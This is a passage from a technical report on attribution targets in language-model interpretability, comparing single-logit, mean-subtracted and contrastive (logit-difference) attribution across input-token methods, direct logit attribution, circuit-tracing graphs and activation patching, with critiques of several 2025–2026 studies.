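Whichever output one measures, deleting words may also change it just because the resulting sentence is unlike the fluent text the model learned from. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh avoid this by having a second language model, the editor, rewrite the important words instead.

They train each editor to restore texts in which 5% to 50% of the tokens are masked, given each text's label. To test an attribution, they mask the 10% of tokens with the highest scores and give the editor the label that the tested model ranked second. The editor fills the gaps with words that suit that label. If the tested model doesn't change its answer, they mask another 10%, up to 50%. A better attribution should need fewer changes.

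The tested model was Gemma-2b, in a version fine-tuned for each task and a general version trained to follow instructions. Two tasks were to classify film reviews as positive or negative, using single sentences from SST-2 and full reviews from IMDB. The third was to sort AG-News articles into four topics. The three editors were GPT-J with 6 billion parameters and two Pythia models with 1.4 billion and 2.8 billion.

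The editing kept the text more natural. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh counted a text as unusual if the model assigned it a lower likelihood than 99% of the originals. For the instruction-following model on SST-2, deleting the top tokens made between 20% and 81% of the sentences unusual, depending on the attribution method, while editing made between 1% and 11% unusual. For the fine-tuned model, almost no texts counted as unusual, even after deletions. On the instruction-following model, largely the same attribution methods came out best with all three editors, whereas deleting tokens, masking them and replacing them with a placeholder gave conflicting rankings.

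The table shows the average percentage of tokens masked before the answer changed or the test reached its limit, averaged over the three editors. Each task had 200 examples.

| Method | Fine-tuned: SST-2 | IMDB | AG-News | General: SST-2 | IMDB | AG-News |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm (absolute values) | 33.5 | 30.6 | 44.0 | 41.2 | 42.8 | 44.5 |
| Gradient norm (Euclidean length) | 33.9 | 31.3 | 43.6 | 41.4 | 42.8 | 44.5 |
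| Gradient times input | 41.0 | 36.3 | 43.3 | 43.2 | 41.6 | 43.4 |
| Erasure | 35.2 | 33.3 | 42.6 | 41.1 | 43.2 | 43.3 |
| Integrated gradients | 45.1 | 43.4 | 44.8 | 44.7 | 43.5 | 43.2 |
| KernelSHAP | 45.0 | 43.8 | 44.9 | 43.7 | 43.5 | 42.9 |
| Random order | 45.0 | 43.2 | 44.7 | 44.6 | 45.8 | 43.1 |

Gradient norm and erasure clearly beat a random order on film reviews with the fine-tuned model. The gains shrink to a few points with the general model, and nearly vanish on news articles for both models. Integrated gradients and KernelSHAP do no better than chance on the fine-tuned model, but Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh rescaled the scores of only these two methods before subtracting, which invalidates the contrast.

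Gradient norm may also have succeeded partly because it suits the test. It measures how quickly the gap between two labels could change if a word's embedding moved, and the editor must find a replacement that changes that gap. A signed score measures the current word's contribution, which is slightly different.

All six methods explain the preferred label against a foil, and the editor then pushes the model towards that same foil. The task therefore suits contrastive methods, and the study can't show whether they beat single-logit attribution because it didn't also run the same methods on the preferred label's logit alone. A word that merely marks the text as a film review might raise the logits of "positive" and "negative" together, and it would be useful to know how often the single-logit versions include such words in their first 10%.

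### Looking for a foil when a model fails

In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected wrong answers from small Qwen3 models on four standard benchmarks. For each failure, they asked why the model chose the first wrong token over a correct alternative. They had to find this alternative, the foil, themselves, whereas the tests on grammatical sentences all supplied one. Positive scores mark the parts of the prompt that favoured the wrong token.

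| Benchmark | Task | Model (parameters) | Average length in tokens | Failures | Share usable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following explicit instructions | 0.6 billion | 54 | 265 | 20.8% |
| GAIA2 | Acting as an agent with tools | 4 billion | 12,374 | 300 | 17.0% |
| MATH | Mathematics problems | 0.6 billion | 116 | 91 | 40.7% |
| EvalPlus | Writing code | 0.6 billion | 169 | 270 | 19.6% |

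Four larger language models each proposed a candidate for the first wrong token, and people checked the cases where at least two models agreed. On the three benchmarks with published figures, at least two models chose the same token in 56% to 74% of cases, and chose tokens within three positions of each other in 87% to 89%. An error of even one token matters because the next token usually has different competitors.

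The foil had to be a token that would put the answer back on a correct path if it replaced the wrong token. Tan and colleagues took the highest-ranked such token among the model's ten most likely choices. If there was none, they looked in the top ten of a larger Qwen3 model, and if that also failed, they chose one by hand. They also required the wrong token's logit to exceed the foil's by more than 1, which means the model gave the wrong token at least 2.7 times the foil's probability.

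This process excluded most failures. The search for a foil alone eliminated 67% of the failures on IFEval, 68% on GAIA2, 38% on MATH and 37% on EvalPlus. On EvalPlus, another 43% were excluded because nobody could identify the first wrong token. Part of this loss comes from the strict requirement that the answer recover, which may not happen with a very small model even from a sensible starting point. The exclusions still seriously limit logit differences as a debugging tool, since a single logit or log-probability is available for every token.

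Tan and colleagues tried three more foils on each of 12 failures. On average, 7.5 of the ten input tokens with the highest positive scores stayed the same, which they take as evidence that their conclusions are stable. But all four contrasts for a failure include the logit of the same wrong token, and if that logit dominates the scores, changing the foil will hardly affect them. The high overlap could therefore mean that all the foils were good or that the contrast had little effect on the scores. Comparing the rankings with those for the wrong token's logit alone would have distinguished these explanations, but they report no single-logit control.

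### What the heatmaps explained

Tan and colleagues used AttnLRP for attribution and left out special tokens, such as the beginning-of-text marker, which tend to get large scores whatever the prompt. Two of the researchers then examined each heatmap for a visible reason for the mistake. Where they found none, they used a graph that traces relevance through the layers.

The heatmap alone explained most failures on IFEval, GAIA2 and EvalPlus. On MATH, a substantial share of the failures remained unexplained even with the graph. In an appendix covering 57 failures from IFEval, EvalPlus and MATH, the heatmap alone explained 34 (60%), and the other 23 needed the graph or stayed unexplained. The sample size is uncertain because the appendix describes these 57 as all the usable failures from the three benchmarks, while the percentages in the table above imply about 145.

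A failure counted as "explained" if people saw a plausible reason for it. Before discussing their criteria, the two researchers put a failure in the same category 71% of the time on IFEval, 50% on MATH and 47% on EvalPlus. After the discussion, they agreed on 88% of EvalPlus cases. The 60% is hard to interpret without a comparison, because a heatmap with scrambled scores, or one for a single logit, might also have suggested a plausible reason to a motivated reader.

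In the most common pattern, a relevant part of the prompt had too little influence. In one IFEval example, the user asks for an itinerary in Shakespearean style without any commas, and the model writes "In the land of thy golden halls" followed by a comma. With "and" as the foil, the word "commas" in the instruction gets no negative score, so it did not discourage the mistake. In the 4-billion-parameter model, the same word gets a clearly negative score. This diagnosis is useful but may not need a foil. An instruction against commas should lower the comma's own logit, and there is no obvious reason for it to affect "and", so single-logit attribution could well show the same thing.

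In other failures, an irrelevant token had too much influence. One program should have continued with "range(min" to handle its two arguments in either order, but the model wrote "range(a", and an earlier "(a" in the prompt had a high score.

The mathematical failures are different. In one of them, the model has written that $(1.0175)^{20}$ is about 1.4 and needs the next digit. It gives 0 a higher logit than 1, but the true value is 1.415. The contrast is clear, since one digit is right and the other is wrong, but no word in the prompt favours 0 because the error lies in how the network does the arithmetic. Attributing the output to "1.0175" and "20" would be correct but would not explain the error. A different attribution target would not help. Tan and colleagues suggest following individual neurons.

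They also ran larger models on the failures of the smallest one. The larger models usually gave the correct token a higher logit than the competing one, and their total scores became negative, which the paper presents as evidence that scaling fixes the underlying problem. The negative totals mostly follow from the higher logit for the correct token, because the scores add up to roughly the logit difference (AttnLRP doesn't fully conserve relevance). The examples were also chosen because the smallest model failed on them, so any other model would probably do better. It is more informative that the change occurred in the instructions, whose total was not negative in the smallest model but was clearly negative in the larger ones.

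Finally, Tan and colleagues masked the highest-scoring tokens in 60 failures until the wrong token was no longer the model's first choice:

| Method | Average tokens masked | Failures in which the wrong token lost first place |
|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 1.7 | 100% |
| CP-LRP (another version of LRP) | 2.0 | 100% |
| Gradient | 3.7 | 96.7% |

Masking fewer than two tokens is usually enough to move the wrong token out of first place, so the scores do find words that matter. But any token can replace it, including another wrong one, so the test doesn't check whether the scores explain the preference for the wrong token over the chosen foil. It also doesn't compare the results with masking in random order, and its three rows compare methods rather than targets.

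### Explaining a whole answer

Someone asking where an answer came from often has no single token in mind. *DeltaTrace* adds up the log-probabilities of the tokens in a stored response, which can include the model's reasoning. It then replaces the context with end-of-text markers, scores the same response again, and divides the difference between the two totals among the context tokens.

A gradient describes only very small changes, so it can't divide such a difference exactly. The method therefore runs the model on both prompts and records the values at every step. For a step that turns an input $a$ into an output $h$, it replaces the derivative with the slope between the two runs, $(h_1-h_0)/(a_1-a_0)$. When a step multiplies two changing quantities, the method splits their joint effect equally between them. It then passes these slopes back through the network like gradients, and the resulting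 token scores add up to the full difference.

At the softmax, this produces a contrast with unusual weights. If $p^{1}$ and $p^{0}$ are the probabilities with and without the context, and $\Delta$ is the change between the two runs, then

$$\Delta \log p_t = \Delta z_t - \sum_j a_j\,\Delta z_j, \qquad a_j = \frac{\ell_j}{\sum_k \ell_k}, \qquad \ell_j = \frac{p^{1}_j - p^{0}_j}{\log p^{1}_j - \log p^{0}_j}$$

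The quantity $\ell_j$ is a kind of average of the token's two probabilities. The weights sum to 1, so a shift common to all the logits cancels. A competitor that the context has already suppressed still gets weight, because it was likely without the context. Lyon was such a competitor in the earlier example, where the gradient at the full prompt gave almost no credit to the word that suppressed it. If only that word is masked, the formula above gives Lyon a weight of 0.071 and credits the word with the full 1.14 by which it raised the log-probability of Paris.

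Because of the same feature, tokens that the model is nearly certain of still count toward the total. A token with a probability of 0.999 with the context and 0.01 without it adds 4.6, although its gradient at the full prompt is close to zero. The sum covers every token in the response, including those that only affect wording, so it can't isolate why the model chose one answer over another unless researchers restrict it to the tokens that state the answer.

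*DeltaTrace* reports results for Qwen3-8B on 1,243 examples from 13 tasks. Its deletion test replaces the highest-ranked tokens with end-of-text markers in 20 steps. The score is the area under the resulting curve, so lower is better. For the tasks that have annotated evidence, the table also shows how much of it each method found within a fixed number of tokens. FlashTrace is an earlier method for long responses.

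| Task | Deletion score: AttnLRP | FlashTrace | DeltaTrace | Evidence found: AttnLRP | FlashTrace | DeltaTrace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find two values of one key | 0.140 | 0.069 | 0.060 | 25.4% | 53.5% | 77.8% |
| Find the values of eight keys | 0.377 | 0.352 | 0.429 | 7.6% | 7.7% | 13.6% |
| HotpotQA (combine facts from several passages) | 0.155 | 0.033 | 0.028 | 87.5% | 75.0% | 85.4% |
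| MATH | 0.368 | 0.349 | 0.232 | no key | no key | no key |

DeltaTrace had the best deletion score of seven methods on 10 of the 13 tasks. Under Nguyen's rule, this is the right test for DeltaTrace because it masks tokens the same way DeltaTrace does and scores the same response. This also gives DeltaTrace an advantage over methods built to explain something else. The evidence scores are more independent because they come from an answer key, and DeltaTrace had the best evidence scores on all ten retrieval and variable-tracking tasks.

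The two measures can disagree. On HotpotQA, AttnLRP found the complete evidence in 42 of 48 examples, against 41 for DeltaTrace, yet it had the worst deletion score of all seven methods. With eight keys, DeltaTrace found the most evidence but scored worse than FlashTrace on deletion. These comparisons are also between whole methods, so they don't separate the improvement due to explaining the log-probability of the whole response from that due to the new way of passing scores back.

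### Irrelevant text in long prompts

Very long prompts can help separate errors caused by the attribution method from errors caused by the choice of target. In *The Fragile Truth of Saliency* (NeurIPS 2025, according to its footer), Zhang, Wang and colleagues hid a sentence such as "The password to get into the zone of Hagazin is 'Yin'" in a long stretch of unrelated text and had the model give the password. They measured what share of the attribution for "Yin" fell on the hidden sentence, the question and the opening instructions, which together should receive nearly all of it.

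The table below shows the results for Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. The "ratio" columns, calculated from the published shares, give the average score of a relevant token divided by that of an irrelevant one.

| Method | Share on relevant text, 1,000 tokens | Ratio | Share on relevant text, 4,000 tokens | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal scores for all tokens | 7.5% | 1.0 | 1.9% | 1.0 |
| Gradient norm | 11.5% | 1.6 | 2.3% | 1.2 |
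| Gradient times input | 12.2% | 1.7 | 1.7% | 0.9 |
| AT2 | 21.2% | 3.3 | 6.6% | 3.7 |
| ABO | 41.8% | 8.8 | 18.8% | 12.1 |

AT2, from *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, learns how much each part of the model's attention matters by removing sources and observing how the output changes. Zhang and colleagues propose ABO, which adds an adjustable amount to the attention each token receives, searches for the amounts that make the answer most probable while penalising large ones, and uses these amounts as scores.

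According to the paper's appendix, the two gradient methods explain the probability of "Yin", not its logit. The gradient of a probability already subtracts the competing tokens, weighted by their probabilities. These methods still put about 98% of their scores on irrelevant text in the longer prompts, so attribution to a single logit can't be the cause. ABO also uses the probability of the answer and does far better, so most of the error probably comes from the gradient methods themselves. The study has no single-logit run, so how much a raw logit would add to the error is unknown.

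Zhang and colleagues conclude that existing methods collapse as prompts get longer. That seems right for the gradient methods, whose ratio of relevant to irrelevant token scores also falls, but not for AT2. The relevant tokens' share of AT2's total score drops from 21% to 7% because there is four times as much text, but a relevant token still scores more than three times as much as an irrelevant one. The small scores of thousands of irrelevant tokens add up, so a method could rank every relevant token above every irrelevant one and still have a low share.

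In another experiment that supports this reading, Zhang and colleagues deleted the lowest-scoring tokens from long question-answering prompts and measured how often Qwen3-14B still answered correctly. With half of the tokens gone, accuracy was 79.6% for gradient norm, 81.7% for ABO, and 45.5% for a baseline that scores all tokens equally. Gradient norm fell further behind ABO under heavier pruning, with 41.0% against 65.1% when 90% of the tokens were gone, and 10.1% against 51.2% when 95% were gone. Gradient norm therefore works well enough for discarding half of a prompt, but not for finding the few tokens that matter most.

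## Attribution to components inside the network

So far, this report has mostly covered scores for words in the prompt. To learn how a model arrives at a word, researchers instead score the network's internal components and assemble the important ones into a circuit, a map of the steps from prompt to prediction. They face the same choice of attribution target.

### How direct logit attribution works

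Like ALTI-Logit, direct logit attribution uses the fact that the model's last internal state is a sum of vectors. The components are the embedding of the last token, the attention heads (units that work in parallel inside an attention block) and the feed-forward blocks. If component $c$ adds the vector $o_c$, the state is

$$h = \sum_c o_c$$

The model then normalises this state before it computes the logits. The usual procedure subtracts the average of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation $\sigma$, multiplies each entry by a learned constant and adds another. Only the division is a problem, because $\sigma$ depends on all the components at once. Direct logit attribution therefore freezes $\sigma$ at the value it had in the actual run and applies the same rescaling to every component:

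$$\tilde{o}_c = \gamma \odot \frac{o_c - \bar{o}_c}{\sigma}$$

Here $\bar{o}_c$ is the average entry of $o_c$, $\gamma$ holds the learned multipliers, and $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry. The last step is a dot product with the target token's row of the final matrix, $w_t$, which many papers call its unembedding vector. The component's contribution to the target logit is

$$w_t \cdot \tilde{o}_c$$

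These contributions add up exactly to the logit, apart from a constant that depends on the token but not on the prompt. One run of the model is enough to compute them for every component and token.

Suppose the state has only two entries and there is no rescaling. The row for Paris is $(1, 1)$ and the row for London is $(1, 0)$. A component that writes $(3, 0)$ adds 3 to both logits, like "capital" in the earlier example, and a component that writes $(0, 2)$ adds 2 to Paris alone, like "France". The difference between the rows is $(0, 1)$, so the two components contribute 0 and 2 to the logit difference.

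Mean subtraction is just as simple. Let $\bar{w}$ be the average of all $V$ rows of the final matrix. Replacing $w_t$ with $w_t - \bar{w}$ and adding up the contributions (with the constants included) gives

$$\sum_c (w_t - \bar{w})\cdot \tilde{o}_c = z_t - \frac{1}{V}\sum_j z_j$$

which is the mean-subtracted logit. As with input words, a component that raises only a handful of plausible tokens keeps almost its whole score.

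Direct logit attribution misses two kinds of effect, whatever the target. The first is any effect a component has through later components. An early attention head might copy information about France to the last position, where a later layer turns it into "Paris", and the early head could still score close to zero. The second is a component's effect on $\sigma$, which the method holds fixed. A component can write a large vector that barely affects any logit directly but doubles $\sigma$, which halves the contributions of all the other components. If that cuts the logit gap between Paris and London from 2 to 1, Paris's share of their combined probability falls from 0.88 to 0.73, but the component responsible scores close to zero.

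### A large contribution that every candidate receives

In Gemma-2b, a small open model from Google, much of a token's logit can have little to do with why the model prefers that token over its competitors. When the model correctly completes a prompt about the capital of France with "Paris", some of the largest contributions to the "Paris" logit come from the first few steps. The embedding contributes a large positive amount, and the first attention block contributes a negative amount of about the same size. These steps also contribute strongly to the logits of other capital cities.

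This may happen because Gemma uses the same vectors to represent input tokens and to score output tokens. The last token of the prompt then tends to predict itself at first, and the network has to undo that. Whatever the cause, ranking components by the size of their contribution to the Paris logit would put two at the top that largely cancel and have little to do with France.

The attention block in layer 15 contributes much more to the logit for "Paris" than to the logits for the other capitals, and its head 6 draws heavily on the position of "France". The same linear transformation that maps the vector for "France" to "Paris" also maps several other countries to their capitals. These results make it more plausible that the head looks up a capital than a contribution to one logit would.

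The contrast in this case is informal, since the reader compares several candidates plotted side by side rather than subtracting one from another. The plot also shows what the candidates share, which a single score for the difference would not.

### Basketball, football and other sports

To follow indirect effects as well, *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) replaces the model's feed-forward blocks with a second network that is easier to interpret, called a cross-layer transcoder. Individual neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so the transcoder is trained to reproduce the blocks' outputs from a very large set of units, called features, of which only a few are active at a time. Many features have a recognisable meaning, such as the word "digital" or a tendency to continue with a particular word.

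To build an attribution graph for a given prompt, researchers freeze the attention patterns and the normalisation, and add error terms for whatever the features fail to reproduce. The resulting model gives exactly the same output as the original, and each feature's direct effect on later features and on the logits is linear. The graph shows these effects as edges between nodes, which are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the candidate output tokens. An edge's weight is the activation of its source feature multiplied by the strength of the connection.

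Given the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", an 18-layer research model assigns "basketball" a probability of 65%. The attribution graph has two main paths. One runs from "plays" and "sport" to features that the researchers label "say a sport", which raise the logits of basketball, football and other sports. The other runs from features for Michael Jordan and other celebrities to basketball features, which raise the basketball logit and lower the football logit.

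If the target is the basketball logit, both paths get credit, and the scores don't distinguish a general push towards sports from a specific push towards basketball. They also miss part of the Jordan path's effect, because lowering the football logit doesn't change the basketball logit. If the target is the basketball logit minus the football logit, the Jordan path gets credit for both raising the first and lowering the second. The "say a sport" features get credit only for how much more they raise the basketball logit than the football logit.

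Ameisen and colleagues also suppressed groups of features to test the graph's predictions. Suppressing either the sport features or the Michael Jordan features had a large effect on the basketball logit but a smaller effect on the other group. This supports the interpretation that two parallel paths both contribute to the logit. It doesn't settle which target is better, because a drop in the basketball logit alone can't show whether basketball fell relative to football or every sport fell relative to words like "the".

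Whatever the target, a graph also shows what information moved between positions but not why the model moved it, because the attention patterns are frozen. In another example, the model completes the invented title "The National Digital Analytics Group" with the acronym "NDAG". The word "National" has almost no influence in the graph, and Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the word works mainly by directing attention.

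### The targets that attribution graphs use

An attribution graph can have several targets. Ameisen and colleagues include an output node for each of the most likely tokens, stopping when these account for 95% of the probability or when there are ten of them. They say they chose the 95% threshold arbitrarily.

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) uses graphs of the same kind. Each output node's vector is the token's row of the final matrix minus the average row, so the edges into the node explain the token's logit minus the average logit. Anthropic's *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024) also used the average logit as a baseline for attributing outputs to features.

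A graph with several output nodes still contains the information needed for a contrast. For a target $t$ and a foil $f$,

$$(w_t - \bar{w}) - (w_f - \bar{w}) = w_t - w_f$$

Subtracting a feature's edge to the football node from its edge to the basketball node gives the feature's direct contribution to the logit difference. This only works if the competing token has a node. In the acronym example, the model gives "DAG" a probability of 0.992, which is already above the 95% limit, so the standard graph has only one output node. The limit removes competing tokens when the model is confident, even though one might still want to know why it didn't choose a similar acronym.

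Leaving out the mean subtraction would change only the edges into the output nodes. All of a feature's edges to those nodes would shift by the same amount, but that amount differs between features, so the shift can change which features seem most important for a given token. It can also change the finished graph, because researchers remove the features and edges with the least influence on the logits before they interpret it. The effect may well be large in GPT-2, since subtracting the vocabulary average greatly changed the relevance maps of Chen and colleagues. But those maps scored input words with another method, and other models may have smaller offsets.

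### Asking for a different target

Anthropic released circuit-tracer, an open-source library for making these graphs, on 29 May 2025. Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski, two participants in Anthropic's fellowship programme, developed it with two of the researchers behind *Circuit Tracing* as mentors (Anthropic, *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, 2025). Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) confirm in *circuit-tracer* that the library uses the same rule for output nodes by default. Users can change the number of tokens or attribute to any function of the logits, including the difference between two of them.

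PyPI's *circuit-tracer* page, which documents a version from a fork of the project, lists a tutorial on custom targets, which can be specific tokens or directions inside the network. The command-line options it lists only adjust the number of tokens and the probability limit, so someone who wants a logit difference has to write a little code. This probably matters, because many people will use the default.

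A direction inside the network doesn't have to correspond to a token. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) builds on circuit-tracer to do "concept-targeted attribution", as its subtitle calls it. (A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads some property from a model's internal state.) A concept doesn't compete with 50,000 others in a softmax, so there is no obvious average to subtract. Someone who wants a contrast has to choose another concept to compare it with.

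*ADAG* (2026), an automatic system for finding and describing circuits, adds outputs instead of subtracting them. It multiplies each neuron's activation by the gradient of a sum of model outputs, and keeps the neurons whose scores exceed a set fraction of that sum. In the Paris example, if the sum covered the logits of Paris, London and Rome, a neuron that acted like "capital" would score 9 and one that acted like "France" would score 2. If the sum included both basketball and football, a neuron that raised basketball by 2 and lowered football by 2 would score zero and be left out of the circuit. Adding outputs is a reasonable way to find neurons that support a whole set of likely answers, but it can discard neurons that favor one of those answers over another.

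### A feature that supports 18 and supports 70 more

*Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, shows what can happen when researchers look only at a feature's effect on the chosen token. The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder on the smallest GPT-2 model and gave it the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", whose completion should be a number above 11. They took the ten most likely completions and, for each, selected the 16 features with the strongest edges to it.

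They then computed each feature's contribution to the logits of all two-digit years. A feature in this kind of transcoder writes to several layers, so they added up its outputs to those layers and took the dot product of the sum with each year's row of the final matrix. They repeated this for about 100 prompts with different starting years.

A feature can be the strongest support for a token and still favour one of its competitors. The feature with the strongest edge to "18" also raised many later years, especially those above 60, and its pattern barely changed with the starting year. It helps explain why the model might write 18 rather than 05, but it counts against writing 18 rather than 70, because it raises 70 more.

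Another feature in the study is more relevant to the question about 70. It is active only for starting years between 06 and 14, and it raises the logits of completions from about 10 to 30 and lowers those of larger ones. If a graph used the difference between the "18" and "70" logits as its target, this feature's score would include both effects, and the other feature's score would be negative.

Goodfire interprets high scores as promotion and low or negative ones as weak support or suppression. The published formula uses the raw rows of the final matrix, so the scores include any shift common to all the logits. Such a shift doesn't affect the ranking of years for a given feature and prompt, but it does move the zero point, so a negative score doesn't by itself show that a feature makes a year less likely. Subtracting the average over the two-digit years would give a better zero point than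 subtracting the average over the whole vocabulary, since the years are the relevant competitors.

### Choosing a metric for activation patching

Activation patching tests a component's importance by copying its output from one run of the model into another. For example, a researcher might run the model on "The capital of France is" and copy one component's output into a run on "The capital of Italy is". If the prediction moves towards Paris, the component carries information about the country. The researcher has to choose an output to measure, usually called the metric, which plays the same role as an attribution target.

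Using two similar prompts already removes some of the effects that the candidates share. Suppose that in the invented Paris model, "Italy" adds 2 to the Rome logit. "Capital" appears in both prompts and has the same effect in both, so copying the component that responds to it changes nothing, even if the metric is the Paris logit alone. Copying the component that responds to the country raises the Paris logit by 2 and lowers the Rome logit by 2, so the measured effect is 2 if the metric is the Paris logit and 4 if it is the difference between the two logits.

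The choice of metric matters more if the prompts differ in the shared evidence. If the second prompt replaces "capital" with an unrelated word, copying the "capital" component back adds 3 to the Paris logit but nothing to the difference between the Paris and London logits. Someone who measures only the Paris logit might conclude that this component carries information about France.

Probability reflects all the competitors at once, but using it to measure a component's effect can make the same component look important in one run and unimportant in another. Suppose a component lowers the Paris logit by 2. The probability of Paris falls by 0.46 on the French prompt, where it starts at 0.78, but by only 0.09 on the Italian prompt, where it starts at 0.11. The logit difference between Paris and Rome falls by 2 in both cases. A metric based on probability can therefore miss components that lower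 the logit of a token that is already unlikely.

Patching every component separately takes many runs, and *Attribution Patching* describes a shortcut. If $a$ is a component's output and $m$ is the metric, the effect of copying the output from the clean run into the corrupted one is approximately

$$(a_{\text{clean}} - a_{\text{corrupted}})\cdot \nabla_a m$$

with the gradient taken in the corrupted run. Two forward runs and one backward pass are enough to estimate the effect for every component. The estimate assumes that the metric responds to each activation in a straight line. A logit difference at least avoids the additional curve of the softmax, while a probability flattens out near 0 and 1. If the corrupted prompt has made the target very unlikely, the gradient of its probability is tiny and badly underestimates a patch that restores the right answer.

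The logit difference became popular through work on indirect-object sentences, like the earlier one in which Lee gives Evelyn a grape. According to *D02 — Logit Diff Recovery*, a page from a project on the validity of interpretability research, Wang and colleagues' *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) introduced it as the main metric for this task. The target is "Evelyn" and the foil is "Lee". Both are names from the prompt, so anything that merely promotes names from the prompt supports them equally. A component that only lowered the logit of "Lee", the repeated name, would make "Evelyn" more likely. It would score zero under attribution to the logit of "Evelyn" alone, but it gets credit under attribution to the logit difference.

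A logit difference leaves out all other tokens, so it can be misleading about whether a patch or circuit works. A patch that lowers the Paris and London logits by 10 each leaves their difference unchanged, even though the model would now answer "Rome". Also tracking the target's probability or the most likely token would catch this failure.

### Why a sport at all?

The main objection to contrastive attribution of components is that it removes what the target and foil have in common, which may be the interesting part. A model that completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" has to work out that the next word should be a sport, and then which sport. With football as the foil, the explanation covers the choice of basketball over football but leaves out most of the step that made any sport likely. In the acronym example, Ameisen and colleagues point out that the model also has to decide to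 write an acronym, and they find features for being inside one. Those features would largely cancel if the foil were another acronym. If someone wants to know why a model answered a harmful request, using a different harmful answer as the foil could remove the decision to answer from the explanation.

An example with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. Suppose a "say a sport" path adds 6 to the logits of basketball, football, baseball and golf, which all start at 0. A Jordan path adds 2 to basketball's logit and subtracts 1 from football's. All the other tokens together add 650 to the softmax denominator. Basketball then has a probability of 0.65, as in the experiment.

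| Attribution target | "Say a sport" path | Jordan path |
|---|---|---|
| Basketball logit | 6 | 2 |
| Basketball logit minus football logit | 0 | 3 |
| Log-probability of basketball, by removing the path | 4.06 | 1.29 |

The probability of "basketball" falls to 0.18 without the Jordan path and to 0.01 without the "say a sport" path. The single-logit ranking correctly identifies the path that raises this probability more, as it did in the variant of the Paris example with stronger irrelevant tokens. A logit difference between "basketball" and "football" would give the "say a sport" path a score of zero. That score is correct for the question of why the model favors "basketball" over "football", but treating it as a full explanation of "basketball" would miss the larger influence.

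One doesn't have to choose between the two explanations. Let $S$ be the set of sports and $P(S)$ their combined probability. Then

$$\log p_t = \log P(S) + \log \frac{p_t}{P(S)}$$

The first term measures how likely the model is to name any sport, and the second measures how likely it is to choose basketball if it does. The table shows how much removing each path lowers each term.

| Path removed | Naming a sport at all | Choosing basketball among sports | Total |
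|---|---|---|---|
| "Say a sport" | 4.061 | 0 | 4.061 |
| Jordan | 0.186 | 1.108 | 1.294 |

The Jordan path also makes a sport slightly more likely, because it raises basketball by more than it lowers football. This split requires a list of the relevant alternatives, which is easy to write for sports but harder for an ordinary sentence. It shows that the objection applies to relying on one narrow contrast, not to using contrasts in general, because naming any sport is itself a contrast between sports and everything else.

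A step that drops out of the attribution because the target and foil share it reappears when the foil differs in that step. For example, Hanna and colleagues asked Gemma-2, a later model than the one above, to complete "Fact: The state containing Dallas has its capital in". They found features for Texas as an intermediate step and labeled another group of features "say a capital city". They then reversed and amplified the Texas features and switched on features for California, which they had found with a similar prompt about Oakland.

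| Next token | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|
| Austin | 0.441 | 0.087 |
| Sacramento | at most 0.036 | 0.303 |
| not | 0.077 | 0.077 |
| the | 0.053 | 0.041 |

The logarithm of the ratio between two tokens' probabilities equals the difference between their logits, so these figures show how the result depends on the foil. The logit gap between Austin and "not" shrank by 1.6, while the gap between Austin and Sacramento changed by at least 3.8 and switched sign. The intervention changed which capital the model favored, but the model still mostly favored a capital over a function word. This is consistent with separate steps for identifying the state and for raising the logits of capitals, although the experiment altered only the features for states. Sacramento is the right foil for studying how the model identifies the state. "Not" would be better for studying how it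 raises the logits of capitals, because the effects of features that raise all capitals would no longer cancel.

Hanna and colleagues found a similar division when they gave Gemma-2 the Spanish prompt "Hecho: Michael Jordan juega al", which the model should continue with "baloncesto", the Spanish word for basketball. The graph has some features for basketball and sports and others for Spanish. When the researchers reversed the Spanish features, the model continued in English with "basket for the Boston Celtics". The English word "basketball" would be a suitable foil for finding what determines the language, since both words name the same sport, and the Spanish word for football would be suitable for finding what determines the sport.

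Ameisen and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's commercial models, completes "calc: 36+59=" with 95. One path works out the last digit from the 6 and the 9, and others estimate the size of the sum. The model needs both kinds of path to reach the answer, so there is no obvious shared step to set aside. With 85 as the foil, the features for the last digit should cancel, leaving those for size. With 94, the features for size should mostly cancel, leaving those for the last digit.

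The researchers didn't compute these contrasts, but their interventions support the division. When they suppressed the features for the 6, the size features stayed mostly intact and the model confidently answered 98, as though it had added 9 to 9 for the last digit. Suppressing the features for the 9 gave 91 rather than the 92 expected by the same reasoning, so the account isn't exact. Attribution to the logit of 95 would credit both kinds of feature without showing what each contributes, and either foil alone would show only half of the calculation.

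## Comparisons with human explanations and predictions

The case for contrastive attribution rests partly on how people explain things. Someone who asks "why P?" usually means "why P rather than Q?", where Q is an alternative they have in mind. Researchers generally credit this account to the philosopher Peter Lipton, who set it out in 1990. In a 2019 survey of the social sciences, Tim Miller recommended it to people who build AI systems that give explanations.

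### Why P rather than Q?

Jacovi and colleagues illustrate the account with a hiring decision. The causes of a company hiring Person X include X's application, degree and experience. An explanation of why the company hired X rather than not hiring them leaves out the application, because X would have applied either way. An explanation of why it hired X rather than Person Y also leaves out a degree that both of them have.

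*A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025) summarises Lipton's difference condition as the requirement that an explanation of "why P rather than Q" identify a causal difference between the two. Taking a logit difference applies much the same rule to a network. The word "capital" raises the logits for Paris and London equally, so its effect cancels when one is subtracted from the other.

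Jacovi and colleagues expect contrastive explanations of models to help readers in two ways. Such explanations give readers fewer causes to consider, and they name the foil, which readers would otherwise supply themselves, perhaps wrongly. The case studies in the paper examine models and do not study how readers respond.

People can guess the wrong foil. When someone asked the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robbed banks, he answered that banks were where the money was. He explained why he robbed banks rather than other places, but the question was why he robbed anything at all.

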